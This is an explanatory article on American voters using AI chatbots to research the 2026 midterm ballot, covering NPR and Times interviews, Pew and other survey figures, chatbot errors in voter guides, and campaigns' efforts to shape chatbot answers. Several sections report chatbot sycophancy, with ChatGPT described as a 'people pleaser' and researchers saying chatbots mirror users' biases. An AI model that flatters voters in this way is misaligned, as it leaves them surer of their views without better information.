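# NPR's report on voters using AI chatbots to choose candidates in the 2026 midterms

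## What NPR reported, and how voters used chatbots

On October 5, 2026, the American public radio network NPR published a report by Maham Javaid on voters who were using ChatGPT and other AI chatbots to research their ballots before the November 3 midterm elections. The report also ran under the headline "Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates". It focuses on a West Virginia man who spent hours going over his ballot with ChatGPT but still thought it agreed with him too readily. Javaid also spoke to people who used chatbots for other political purposes, and to a researcher who doubted that such conversations teach voters much.

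A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a program that answers questions in conversation. Each of these uses a large language model, a system that developers train on large amounts of text to produce likely and useful continuations of what a user types. The model answers using patterns learned in training, which ends on some date. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) explains that Claude will therefore not automatically have information about candidate announcements, news coverage or results that came after its "knowledge cutoff".

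The usual remedy is web retrieval, in which the chatbot searches the web and bases its answer on the pages it finds. According to Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026), people who monitored chatbots during California's primary saw answers that covered a prominent candidate's 2020 run for president but missed that he was now running for governor. Answers that drew on a web search picked up breaking news within hours. Higher Ground Labs invests in technology for progressive campaigns and has an interest in persuading them that chatbots matter, but this failure is what one would expect from a model working only from its training data.

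U.S. midterm elections fall halfway through a president's four-year term. Voters elect the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. On the same ballot, they may also choose a governor, state legislators, judges, county officers and school board members, and decide on local taxes. The contests for lesser offices, called down-ballot races, usually get little news coverage. Before Wisconsin's August primary, for example, Schmidt (2026) wrote in *Wisconsin’s primary is Tuesday. Here’s what to know* that the governor's race had largely dominated the narrative, although the ballot also included many other statewide and legislative contests. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* attributes low American turnout partly to long ballots and frequent elections. It adds that voter guides help, but that people who know little about politics are the least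 likely to open one.

### Adam Johnson's ballot

Adam Johnson, 40, of Morgantown, West Virginia, began by asking ChatGPT to list the races on his ballot, then looked further into the candidates and issues he cared about. According to Tech Times UK's *Voters Are Turning to ChatGPT for Election Advice* (2026), which retells the NPR interview, the chatbot told him it could discuss his guiding principles and compare candidates by criteria he selected, but should not manipulate his political views or tell him how to vote.

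Johnson's principles do not fit neatly into a party. He usually votes Republican, but he may choose a Democrat or a third party if the Republican belongs to Donald Trump's MAGA movement. For the Senate race, ChatGPT compared Shelley Moore Capito, the sitting Republican senator, with her challenger, Fetty Anderson, and Johnson asked it to also consider his views on immigration and refugees. ChatGPT did not assign positions for which it had no evidence. Leaving such gaps is useful to voters because a challenger usually has a thinner record than a sitting senator, and a language model could easily fill the gaps with views typical of the challenger's party.

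Johnson supplied the criteria and nominally made the decision, but the chatbot chose which facts to give him. He described ChatGPT to NPR as a "people pleaser" that would say good things about whatever a user already favored. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

Rafael Batista, a postdoctoral fellow at Johns Hopkins University who studies the effects of AI on society and behavior, told NPR that the harm might come from a chatbot selecting material that reinforces the way a voter already leans. The voter would then become surer of a choice "without necessarily learning more about the world". Batista added that outsiders can't easily tell which biases shape an answer, because AI companies don't disclose the details of how they train their commercial models or how the models pick sources.

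When asked for a response, an OpenAI spokesperson referred NPR to the company's election page. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says that the company monitors bias to keep ChatGPT's responses politically neutral. This only partly answers the objection, because a chatbot could flatter Democrats and Republicans equally, pass any test of partisan balance, and still leave both more certain of what they already thought. The same page says that OpenAI designs the model not to conceal relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge a user. That comes closer to addressing Batista's worry, though it is a statement of intent.

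### Tables, fact checks and tools for other voters

Johnson had a long discussion with ChatGPT. Others in the NPR report used chatbots for narrower tasks. Some looked up lesser-known candidates in down-ballot races, where local news coverage has declined, and some checked claims that had gone viral. Lisa Veldran, who used to work for the city council in Madison, Wisconsin, had Google's Gemini build a table comparing the candidates in the state's primary for governor. That was the best-covered contest on the Wisconsin ballot, so the table presumably helped her organize information more than find it. Tech Times UK reports that Veldran sees chatbots as a research tool that should not determine her vote, and that she wonders who is behind the technology and what they ultimately want.

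Lakshmi Iyer, a 50-year-old author in Pennsylvania, used Claude to create Ballot Lookup, a nonpartisan volunteer site where Pennsylvanians can find out who is on their ballots. She did not use AI to research her own ballot. BallotPal, another Pennsylvania project, is a chatbot that writes its replies using only passages from the campaign websites of Democratic candidates in the state. If a candidate's site doesn't cover an issue, BallotPal may have no answer, which its makers accept for the sake of accuracy. That accuracy is limited because campaign websites give the candidates' own accounts of themselves.

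### The voters in The New York Times

On July 4, three months before NPR's report, The New York Times published similar interviews by Jennifer Medina, mostly with people who had just voted in primaries. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the text as *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026). Like NPR's, these interviews show how people use chatbots but not how many do. Estimating that number requires surveys, such as one in September by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, in which about one in five voters reported consulting chatbots for election news and voting. A reporter looking for voters who use chatbots will also tend to find the ones who liked the experience enough to talk about it.

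Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles County, faced dozens of local contests. She photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for, but Claude declined to say. When she asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with voting strategically, Claude gave her voter guides and a detailed description of each race. In the mayoral race, she wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican who for a while looked likely to take one of the two places in the general election. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a member of the City Council.

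This kind of advice is harder for a chatbot to give than a summary, because it depends on a forecast of how everyone else will vote. Bass and Raman advanced and Pratt did not, but that result doesn't show whether the forecast was accurate.

Chris Johnson of Atlanta (no connection to the Johnson in West Virginia) is a 58-year-old registered Republican who thinks of himself as a libertarian and has voted in every Georgia election for 40 years. Before the May primary, he asked ChatGPT which candidate was the most libertarian. It also declined to answer directly at first, so he told it to go by the candidates' voting history. It then suggested Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary of state, who was running for governor. A secretary of state doesn't vote in the legislature, so any voting record behind that suggestion must have dated from before Raffensperger took that office. Johnson used to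 work out his choices from the print edition of the local paper, and the ease of the new method bothered him. He told the Times that he felt "a bit lazy" and said, "I am not sure that everything was correct."

Robert Siebelink, a 54-year-old Democrat in Corona, California, faced 61 candidates for governor alone. He uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which candidates best fitted his values. He narrowed the governor's race to Xavier Becerra and Tom Steyer, asked how to vote strategically between them, and chose Becerra. He filled in the whole ballot in less than half an hour. He called it the most informed voting he had ever done and compared it to having coffee with a political expert who had read all the research.

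In Baltimore, Rikki Powers, a 31-year-old Democrat, asked Claude for bullet points on each candidate because he wanted a broader view than campaign websites gave him. He opened some of the links to check them before filling in his ballot. He estimated that the research took an hour, compared with probably 20 hours the last time he voted. He was happy to upload a blank ballot, but for privacy he would never tell an AI how he had voted.

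The voters reported these time savings themselves, and nobody checked their ballots for what the faster method had missed. Siebelink's remark also shows why Batista's warning is hard to test with interviews. Voters will report feeling well informed whether they learned a great deal in half an hour or only had their own opinions repeated to them in better prose. The people Medina interviewed said that AI let them vote with more confidence, which is consistent with either case.

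### One voter's prompt, and what came back

The interviews include little of what the chatbots wrote. The blogger Scott Alexander published whole answers in *Use AI This Election* (2026), an account of using Claude for the same California primary. Unlike Taylor, he began by describing himself as a centrist liberal who wants more housing built and is wary of government overreach but not a strict libertarian. He listed Kelsey Piper, Matt Yglesias and Ezra Klein as his favorite political writers. For each race he asked for the candidates' biographies, policies and endorsements, the most important differences between them, and advice. Claude gave the advice without the hesitation that Taylor and Chris Johnson had encountered. One blogger's transcript isn't enough to explain the difference, but in all three cases the chatbot named a candidate once the voter had supplied some standard to judge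 by.

For state superintendent of public instruction, Claude pieced together the views on schools of Piper, one of the three writers, and compared eight candidates against them. Al Muratsuchi ranked first, mainly because he had co-written a law that funded phonics-based reading instruction. Claude used a journalist's opinions, as it understood them, in place of those of a voter who had said only that he liked her work. Alexander voted for Joshua Newman, with Muratsuchi a close second choice, but still thought Claude's answer was better than any voter guide he had seen.

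A chatbot can find information about contests that few people follow, such as Measure A, a local tax of $48 per parcel of land to support community colleges. Claude's answer described the college district's past trouble with its accreditor and its turnover of chancellors. It also reported that a flooring company with contracts from the district had given $75,000 to the campaign for the tax, about half of the total raised. Claude then leaned weakly towards yes. Few voters would have found the flooring company's donation by themselves, and even fewer would check that the claim was true.

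Alexander graded Claude on ten races in which he had been unsure. An A meant that Claude recommended the candidate he eventually voted for, a B his second choice in a large field, a C a pick he disagreed with but could understand, and an F somebody he hated. Claude got five As, three Bs and two Cs. Alexander gave these grades after reading Claude's advice, and he describes the advice in one race as crucial to deciding what to research further. Some of the agreement may therefore be because Claude influenced his choices, rather than because it understood his preferences.

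By his account, Claude missed some of his choices because it treated him almost as a single-issue voter, since he had told it about little besides housing and abundance. It also seems to have inferred from the word "liberal" that he leaned Democratic, and it steered away from Republicans more than he wanted. And it passed over fringe candidates with no chance of winning, whom he likes to support in races that don't matter. At the end he told Claude to ignore his beliefs and say whom it would recommend to a stranger. It changed four of its picks, and he preferred three of the new ones. This was one voter in an informal trial, but it suggests that a short self-description can make the advice worse.

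David Rand, a Cornell University professor who studies how AI persuades people, told the Times that AI tends to mirror users' biases and to present candidates from the voter's own perspective. He had also used it himself for a school board election. He uploaded an hour-long video of a candidates' forum and asked which candidates came closest to his values, and friends who followed local politics more closely endorsed his picks. Uploading the video gave the chatbot evidence that a web search might not have found, since there may be very little online about down-ballot races. It did not address the mirroring, because he still asked the chatbot to judge candidates by his values.

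Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, would prefer election tools that rely on a curated and verified database over ones that pull from across the internet, but he was reluctant to dismiss the existing chatbots because most voters were never going to spend hours in the county clerk's office. He told the Times that a year earlier he would have sent voters to an internet search, but the chatbots had been getting more accurate. He was still concerned that they benefit candidates who are vocal in the local press and on social media, because those candidates leave more for a chatbot to find. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer text, campaign strategists have also begun publishing more material online in formats that suit chatbots, such as bullet points.

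## How many voters asked a chatbot about the election

The best estimate of how many Americans asked chatbots about the election comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan organization that surveys a standing panel of randomly selected Americans. In a Pew survey of 5,273 adults from October 12 to 18, 2026, 8% said they were using AI chatbots for information about that year's elections.

Van Green (2026) presented the 8% figure as low in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*. On November 2, the day before the election, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information. The two accounts are compatible, since 8% of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States is about 22 million people.

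### What Pew's respondents wanted to know

About half of American adults use chatbots, and 15% of those users were asking about the election. FingerLakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news site's summary of Pew's detailed results, lists their purposes. Respondents could name more than one. Of those asking about the election, 76% wanted to know candidates' positions on issues. 71% were checking something they had heard or read elsewhere, which suggests that many people used chatbots alongside other news rather than in place of it. 65% wanted to know about candidates' lives and careers, 40% wanted practical information about registration, polling places and voting by mail, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for.

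About 3.2% of adults (40% of 8%), or between eight and nine million people, went to a chatbot for help deciding how to vote. Fewer may have asked it to name a candidate, since someone who asked only which issues to weigh could also have answered yes.

These numbers are approximate. Pew reported a margin of sampling error of 1.5 percentage points for the full sample, but pollsters usually quote the margin for a result of 50%, where sampling error is largest. The error is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the share who gave the answer. For a share of 8%, the margin is closer to 0.8 points, which gives a range of about 19 to 24 million people. Using the full 1.5 points would widen the range to between 6.5% and 9.5%, or 18 to 26 million people.

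The estimate for voting advice is less certain because it rests on the 427 respondents who used chatbots for election information. The margin of error for that group was 5.7 points, so the 40% could be anything from 34% to 46%. Combining the lowest values of both shares gives 6 million people, and combining the highest gives 12 million. Both shares are unlikely to be off by that much in the same direction, so a more reasonable range is 7 to 10 million.

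The 8% figure could also be off for reasons other than sampling error. Of the panel members whom Pew invited to this survey, 88% responded, but the rate falls to 3% after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. Pew weights its results to match the population on age and other characteristics, but it's harder to correct for the possibility that people willing to take regular surveys also follow politics more closely, which would make 8% too high. The figure could also be too low, because the survey ended 16 days before the election and missed anyone who first looked at a ballot on the last weekend.

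Pew also counted adults, many of whom don't vote in midterms. Among those under 50, 11% were using chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of those 50 and older. Pew said this broadly follows the age gap in overall chatbot use. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a February survey in which 57% of the younger group and 28% of the older group used ChatGPT. Older adults were about half as likely to use ChatGPT, but only a little more than a third as likely to ask a chatbot about the election. Some of that difference may be due to rounding. The younger group, which used chatbots more, is also much less likely to vote in midterms.

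### Why other polls found more

The polling firm Change Research surveyed 1,892 registered voters from May 5 to 10, 2026, and 15% of them, nearly twice Pew's figure, thought it at least somewhat likely that they would ask a chatbot about the candidates. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, a newsletter post by the group that commissioned the questions, reports higher figures for news articles (68%), Google Search (62%), conversations with friends, family or colleagues (62%), candidates' websites (57%) and social media (53%). Most respondents (58%) thought it very unlikely that they would use a chatbot.

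Among voters under 35, 21% expected to use a chatbot, compared with 8% of those over 65. The figure was 21% for voters of color and 12% for white voters, and 17% for men and 13% for women. Party made less difference, with 15% of those who planned to vote for a Democrat for Congress likely to use a chatbot and 17% of those who planned to vote for a Republican. Among independents, 68% were very unlikely to use one, compared with 60% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 9% of voters undecided about Congress expected to ask a chatbot, and they were also less inclined to look for information anywhere else.

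The gap between 15% and 8% comes partly from whom the pollsters asked. Registered voters have more reason to research candidates than adults in general. Change Research also recruited respondents through online ads and text messages and surveyed them all online, which may favor people comfortable with new technology. Pew drew its panel at random and interviewed 236 people by telephone.

The questions also measured different things. Change Research asked people about their plans six months before the election, and it is easy to say one is "somewhat likely" to do something sensible before voting. Pew asked what people were already doing. Some of those who planned in May to ask a chatbot will have forgotten, lost interest or found a voter guide first. Others may still have intended to ask one when Pew surveyed them.

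Overoptimistic plans can't explain every high figure, though. The one in five voters in the political consultants' September survey were reporting what they had already done. In April, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reported that roughly 56% of adults never use chatbots to learn about politics, which leaves up to 44% who do so at least occasionally. Verasight surveyed 1,000 people, with a margin of error of 3.4 points, so sampling error is far too small to explain the gap between 44% and 8%.

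The difference in wording probably can explain the gap. "Politics" can include questions about tariffs or a Supreme Court case that have nothing to do with a ballot. The answer choices matter too, as two Pew surveys on news illustrate. In 2025, Pew asked people how often they got news from chatbots, and 2% answered often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely, for a total of 25% (Pew Research Center, *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*). In February 2026, Pew asked chatbot users a yes-or-no question about whether they ever used chatbots to get news, and those who said yes made up 13% of adults. The habit is unlikely to have halved while chatbots were gaining users. More likely, many people who would choose "rarely" on a scale would say no when asked whether they do it.

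Pew's 8% is therefore best understood as the share of adults who, in mid-October, thought of themselves as using a chatbot for the election. The share who had asked one a political question during the year was certainly larger, perhaps several times larger. But in the Verasight survey, 63% were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to vote for, and 38% were completely uncomfortable.

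### Voters who never opened a chatbot

None of these figures include people who got an AI-written answer without looking for one. Google puts an AI Overview, a summary written by a language model, above the ordinary results of many searches. A voter who searches for a candidate's name may read one without thinking of it as using AI.

In Pew's February survey, 60% of adults said they read AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they did not, and 10% weren't sure. If the 62% of registered voters who planned to look up candidates on Google read summaries at the same rate, about 37% of registered voters could have seen AI-written election information there. That is more than four times the share Pew found using chatbots for the election. This is a rough guess because it assumes that searches for candidates produce a summary, and it's unclear how often they do. *What We Now Know About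 AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that tests by Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton University, found that the language of an election question affected whether Google offered an Overview.

Many of these readers did not want to consult AI. In the Change Research poll, 58% of voters were very unlikely to use a chatbot and 62% were likely to use Google Search. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of registered voters were in both groups and could still encounter AI through Google.

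People may also stop searching once they see a summary. Lieb (2025) found in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, an analysis of browsing from March 2025, that people who encountered an AI summary were less likely to click through to other websites than people who did not. The analysis covered Google use in general, and voters may be more careful when they read about a candidate. But a summary seems to settle short factual questions, such as whether a judge is running unopposed.

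### Was the number growing?

Javaid's *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* (2026), the NPR report from October 5, claims an increase in its headline, but the summary printed with it more cautiously describes "some voters" trying something new. To measure an increase, a pollster would have to ask the same question before two elections. Pew Research Center's nearest equivalent from the 2024 campaign, *Americans’ use of ChatGPT is ticking up* (2024), reported that about four in ten Americans did not trust election information from ChatGPT. That figure measures trust rather than use, so it doesn't provide a starting point for the 8%.

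The indirect evidence for growth is nevertheless strong. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) puts chatbot use at 49% of adults in February 2026, up from 33% in August 2024. ChatGPT use rose from 23% in early 2024 to 34% a year later and 44% in February 2026.

In 2024, Pew asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had *ever used* one. In 2026, it asked everyone whether they *ever use* one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would count as a user under the first wording but probably not under the second, so the real increase may be somewhat larger than 16 points. The 2024 survey didn't ask the 28% who had heard nothing about chatbots, but few of them are likely to have used one.

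NPR was very probably right that the number of people asking chatbots about the election had grown, but nobody has measured how fast. If 8% of adults had already been doing so in 2024, with no growth since, they would have made up about one in four of all the people who had ever tried a chatbot by that August. In October 2026, after people had had two more years to get used to these tools, the share was 15% of users. It is hard to see why the earlier, less experienced group would have been so much more likely to ask about the election.

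Election use of chatbots also had plenty of room to grow. In February, 42% of adults used chatbots to search for information, about five times the share who were using them for the election in October. A photo caption in McQue's report mistakenly gives the 42% as a share of chatbot users. Pew's tables show that it is a share of all adults, and that the figure among chatbot users is 86%. If the caption were right, only about a fifth of adults would have searched for information this way.

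Trust in AI doesn't seem to have grown as quickly as its use. When Change Research asked whether AI tools or the candidates gave more accurate information about candidates, 36% chose the candidates, 14% chose AI, and 36% thought neither was accurate.

The post on the Change Research poll also compares chatbots with the early web. The share of voters who looked for political information online was 4% in 1996, 18% in 2000 and 29% in 2004. Pew's 8% falls between the 1996 and 2000 figures, though it is a share of adults, not voters.

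### Counting conversations instead of people

AI companies can see what people ask instead of relying on their memory. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, published on October 14, 2026, analyzed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of American conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer app, involved politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. In about 0.01%, or one in 10,000, users asked to be told whom or what to vote for.

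Anthropic's 0.01% is a share of conversations, so it doesn't mean that one voter in 10,000 asked for such advice. Someone who uses Claude for work may hold dozens of conversations a week and ask about a ballot in only one. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 users each hold 20 conversations a week during the ten weeks before an election, or 20,000 in total. If three of them ask once whom to vote for, the requests make up 0.015% of conversations, but 3% of users have made one. Anthropic's 0.01% and the 3% of adults in Pew's survey could therefore both be correct.

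In about one in fifty election conversations on Claude, the user asked whom or what to vote for, while 40% of the election users in Pew's survey wanted suggestions about how to choose. This second apparent conflict has a similar explanation to the first. Pew counted everyone who had ever wanted such suggestions, even if most of their questions were about other things. Pew's wording was also broader. A voter who asks Claude to compare two candidates on housing might tell Pew that this was help with choosing, while Anthropic might classify it as a request for information.

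The 0.01% is also unreliable because it represents about 25 conversations, even if all 250,000 were American. Claude's users are not typical of chatbot users either. In February, 6% of adults used Claude and 44% used ChatGPT, so what people asked Claude is weak evidence of what ChatGPT users asked.

Anthropic has an interest in showing that few people ask its product how to vote, but data from other chatbots support the general pattern. Jonathan Nagler, who co-directs New York University's Center for Social Media, AI and Politics, examined questions put to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and ChatGPT conversations that users had donated. Bode and Groome report that between 5% and 18% of the queries were political, and that users asked for facts much more often than for judgments. Anthropic's 5.75% is near the bottom of that range. Bode and Groome call the pattern consistent with Pew's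 8%, but that compares shares of queries with a share of people, and the two could move in opposite directions. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of data released by Anthropic, also found that people sought information more than recommendations, and did so more as elections approached.

That last finding matters for Pew's estimate because Pew finished its survey more than two weeks before Election Day. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), published on December 3, reports that on Election Day about 10% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics and more than 5% were specifically about elections or voting. The second figure is roughly ten times the share in the October post. Some of those conversations must have been about results rather than how to vote, but an increase that large suggests that many people asked their first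 election question after Pew's survey ended. A survey of people who had already voted would show how many, but no pollster appears to have published one by early December.

Anthropic also reports that more people used Claude during these midterms than during any previous US election. This is weak evidence that voters' habits are changing, since Claude was gaining users anyway. It would be better to compare the percentage of use that was election-related, but the company's 2024 and 2026 percentages cover different kinds of use. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* reports that election-related activity was less than 0.5% of use that year and rose to just over 1% in the weeks before the presidential election. Those percentages include the API, which other companies' software uses to query the model, and much of that traffic involves no voter. The 2026 percentages cover only Americans using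 the consumer app.

According to the December post, most people who came to Claude about the election wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. In judicial races, ballot measures and other low-profile contests, they were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding how to vote. Voters facing a list of unfamiliar judges may have little besides the chatbot's answer to guide them, whereas those choosing between two candidates for governor can usually rely on party, advertising and months of news coverage.

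## How a chatbot puts together an answer about a ballot

A voter with a long list of unfamiliar contests might type "make me a voter guide for my address" into a chatbot. To answer well, the chatbot has to identify the electoral districts for that address, find out which offices are up for election there, who is running and what they stand for, choose which web pages to rely on, and write a summary. A mistake at any step can spoil the guide. Chatbots may not follow this order, and their makers don't publish the details.

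The Washington Post asked six chatbots for such guides and reported on October 24, 2026, that the chatbots had made serious errors. Wilkins (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* that the Post examined 3,000 guides, and describes several of the mistakes, which seem to have arisen at different steps.

### Districts and offices

Training data is of little use for matching an address to its congressional district. A language model learns which words tend to go together, and few pages pair a particular house with its district. Official lookup tools turn the address into a point on a map and check which boundary encloses it. A chatbot that relies on web retrieval usually has to find the answer written out in text. A page about the voter's city or ZIP code may not be enough, because district lines often cut through both.

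Outdated pages can also lead to wrong answers. Texas and California, among other states, adopted new congressional maps in 2025, so a page that gave the right district in 2024 could be wrong for 2026. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) similarly says that a chatbot's answer about a polling place is only as good as its latest stored source for that address.

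According to Wilkins, the chatbots in the Post's test failed to find the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time, and when they did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time. The natural reading is that the 22% refers only to the guides that named a district, in which case about 11% of all guides named the wrong district and 41% named the right one. If it refers to all guides, 30% named the right one.

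The article's subheading calls the 48% an error rate, but leaving out a district is much less harmful than naming the wrong one. A voter can see that a district is missing and look it up on an official website, whereas a guide to the wrong district looks complete. Its information about the House candidates could all be true and properly cited, so checking the sources would not reveal the problem, and the voter would still find different names on the ballot.

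Besides the congressional district, the chatbot needs the voter's state legislative, county and school districts, and their boundaries rarely match.

The next step is to list the offices. When asked for a guide for a Missouri resident, ChatGPT included a U.S. Senate seat that was not up for election. Senators serve six-year terms, and Missouri's two seats next come up in 2028 and 2030. Wilkins's account doesn't explain the mistake, but training data may have contributed. Missouri elected senators in both 2022 and 2024, which produced a lot of text about those races, and a typical midterm guide starts with the Senate. Once a chatbot lists a nonexistent race, it has to find candidates for it, and a search could easily turn up people from an earlier election.

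Chatbots can also leave out a real contest, which is harder for a voter to notice. Finn, Bell and colleagues, writing less than a year before the midterms, found that generative AI tends to skew its answers toward the national level. A guide with that tendency would cover the House race and omit the race for county assessor. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* points out that candidate lists, registration deadlines and polling places are local details that change with every election cycle, so general knowledge of American politics doesn't help much with them.

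### Names on the ballot

In the Post's test, a guide for a Wyoming resident listed people running in municipal elections as candidates for federal seats. Wyoming has only one congressional district, so the mistake must have come when the chatbot matched names to offices, rather than when it matched the address to a district. One possible cause is that retrieval systems often pass the model only extracts from long pages, so a name from a county's full list of candidates may arrive without the heading that gives the office.

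Omitted candidates seem to be more common than misplaced ones. The States United Democracy Center found in tests that the free version of ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in primaries for governor 88.9% of the time, according to CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*. Thania Sanchez, who leads the group's research, said an answer may name the Republican and the Democrat but leave out third-party candidates, so the voter thinks only two people are running.

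A chatbot's usual sources are training data and web retrieval, and either could produce an incomplete list of candidates. Training data may end before the filing deadline. Web retrieval often finds news stories, which tend to name only the leading candidates. That is reasonable in an article about who might win, but a list drawn from the article will leave out the others.

Chatbots also sometimes invent candidates. Before Scotland's parliamentary election in May 2026, researchers at the think tank Demos found several chatbots doing this, according to The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026), which carries a New York Times report by Stuart Thompson and Tiffany Hsu.

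Mia Taylor, Robert Siebelink and Rikki Powers, three of the voters who spoke to the Times for its July 4 article, avoided most of these problems by uploading their ballots. A ballot shows the right contests and every printed name. The Post gave its chatbots a harder task, so its figures for missing and mistaken districts don't apply to voters who start with a ballot. The chatbot still has to read the image correctly and identify the person behind each name, which can be difficult when a candidate for water board shares a name with someone in another state.

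Small error rates also add up over a long ballot. In a hypothetical example, if a chatbot has a 98% chance of getting each of 20 contests right and its errors are independent, it has about a 67% chance (0.98^20) of getting them all right. Real errors are not all independent, since a wrong address can cause errors in several contests at once.

### Candidates who publish more

Once it has the names, the chatbot looks for the candidates' positions. Its training data contains years of votes, speeches and news coverage for a sitting senator but may contain nothing about a first-time candidate, in which case the answer depends on what a web search can find. This difference in available information can give vocal candidates the advantage that concerns Yamil Velez, the Columbia political scientist, even if the chatbot has no political bias.

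Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running in a primary for Missouri's state legislature, was well known in his community. Chatbots could give only basic information about him and missed his focus on helping small businesses, because he hadn't yet written down what his neighbors knew where a chatbot could find it. After he published a question-and-answer page about himself on his campaign website, the chatbots' answers connected his personal history to his policy goals.

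Incumbents have an advantage even when their challengers publish plenty of material. In *How AI Candidate Comparisons Hurt Democratic Challengers*, Labandibar (2026) describes asking ChatGPT who was running for Congress in Ohio's 7th district. ChatGPT offered a "neutral side-by-side comparison" that began with the incumbent's tenure, committee assignments and legislative accomplishments. Before discussing the challenger, it pointed out that only the incumbent had a record in Congress.

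Labandibar, who volunteers to make candidates more visible to chatbots, presents the comparison format as a problem for Democrats. It would hurt a Republican challenging a Democratic incumbent just as much. It is fair to tell voters about experience in office, but a comparison organized around tenure, committees and voting records has several rows that no newcomer can fill, and the blanks can look like a lack of ideas.

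When a chatbot can't find a candidate's position, it can say so, as ChatGPT did for Adam Johnson in West Virginia, or guess from the candidate's party. Saying so is more honest, but a candidate who has said less still comes off worse, because the voter reads only a sentence about them and a whole paragraph about the other candidate.

### Where the answer comes from

When a chatbot searches the web, it turns the voter's request into search queries and receives a list of pages. It takes passages from some of them and gives these to the language model along with the original question. The model writes an answer based largely on those passages. The voter can see which pages the chatbot cited but usually can't see any better ones it passed over.

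According to Wilkins, the false voting information in the Post's guides usually came from websites that were themselves AI-generated. This is partly because there may be no newspaper coverage of a race for county assessor, while a language model can produce a page about every such race in the country for very little money. When a voter asks about the assessor, that page may be the closest or only match. If it contains made-up information, the chatbot will repeat it with a citation. A second AI-written site may copy the first, so finding the same claim on two sites is weak evidence that it's true.

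Chatbots cited the Ballot Brief especially often. On October 30, the Post's Ian Duncan and Kevin Schaul reported on the election reference site, which one man, Ben Torres Ezrick, built using AI. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes their figures. ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers to questions about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, but in the Post's second round of tests it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief too.

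Copilot and ChatGPT were searching the same web, so the large gap between them must come mainly from how each one searches and chooses pages. Claude's change shows that a chatbot's sources can shift between tests, and a voter would have had no reason to notice. The word "dominated" in Werdmuller's headline suits Copilot but is too strong for ChatGPT, which didn't cite the Ballot Brief in 78% of its answers. The percentages also don't show what the chatbots took from the site, which could be a slanted description of a candidate or only the date of the election.

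The final step, writing the summary, can hide these differences between sources. A language model will restate a candidate's own website, a nonprofit guide and an AI-written page in the same style. "Her campaign says she cut spending" becomes "she cut spending", and the voter loses a reason to be skeptical. The Times article of July 4, as printed in The Philadelphia Inquirer, notes that chatbots' confident tone may discourage users from checking the claims. A careful chatbot would keep the attribution in the sentence as well as in a link, because most people won't open the link.

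### Generative engine optimization

Campaigns have noticed that they can influence what chatbots find. Generative engine optimization, or GEO, means writing web content so that chatbots will find and repeat it. Some firms call the same work answer engine optimization. GEO grew out of search engine optimization, but it aims to get a candidate's message into the chatbot's answer rather than move a page up a list of results.

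The most detailed plan to become public is one that Visigent, a firm in Austin, Texas, pitched to Mike Minogue, the Republican challenger to Massachusetts Governor Maura Healey. Reuters obtained the presentation, and its October 26, 2026 report appears in The Jerusalem Post as *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*. Visigent proposed creating hundreds of policy pages suited to chatbots, buying placements on respected websites that chatbots already cite, and producing material for YouTube and Reddit. It would then track how the major chatbots answered political questions and keep changing the content until the answers reflected Minogue's platform. The campaign didn't respond to Reuters, so it's unclear whether it adopted any of the plan.

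CampSight, a tool from the progressive group Run for Something Action Fund, offers Democratic candidates a similar service. It asks the major chatbots questions every day, compares their answers with the campaign's own message, and tells the campaign what to publish, update or restructure. It rated Lloyd's website and his presence on Wikipedia and Ballotpedia, a nonprofit encyclopedia of American elections, as lackluster, and suggested starting threads on Reddit. CampSight runs its tests in a web browser because chatbots give noticeably different answers through the API. Academic audits that use the API may therefore misjudge what voters see.

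These techniques suit the way retrieval works. Many systems cut pages into short passages and look for the ones closest to the question. A heading such as "What will she do about rent?" followed by three plain sentences closely matches a voter's question about rent. The system may never retrieve the same position if the candidate states it forty minutes into a recorded speech. Bullet points help because each one makes sense alone. Publishing hundreds of pages on narrow issues increases the chance that one will match an unusual question, and placing material on other sites can make a campaign's claim look independently confirmed.

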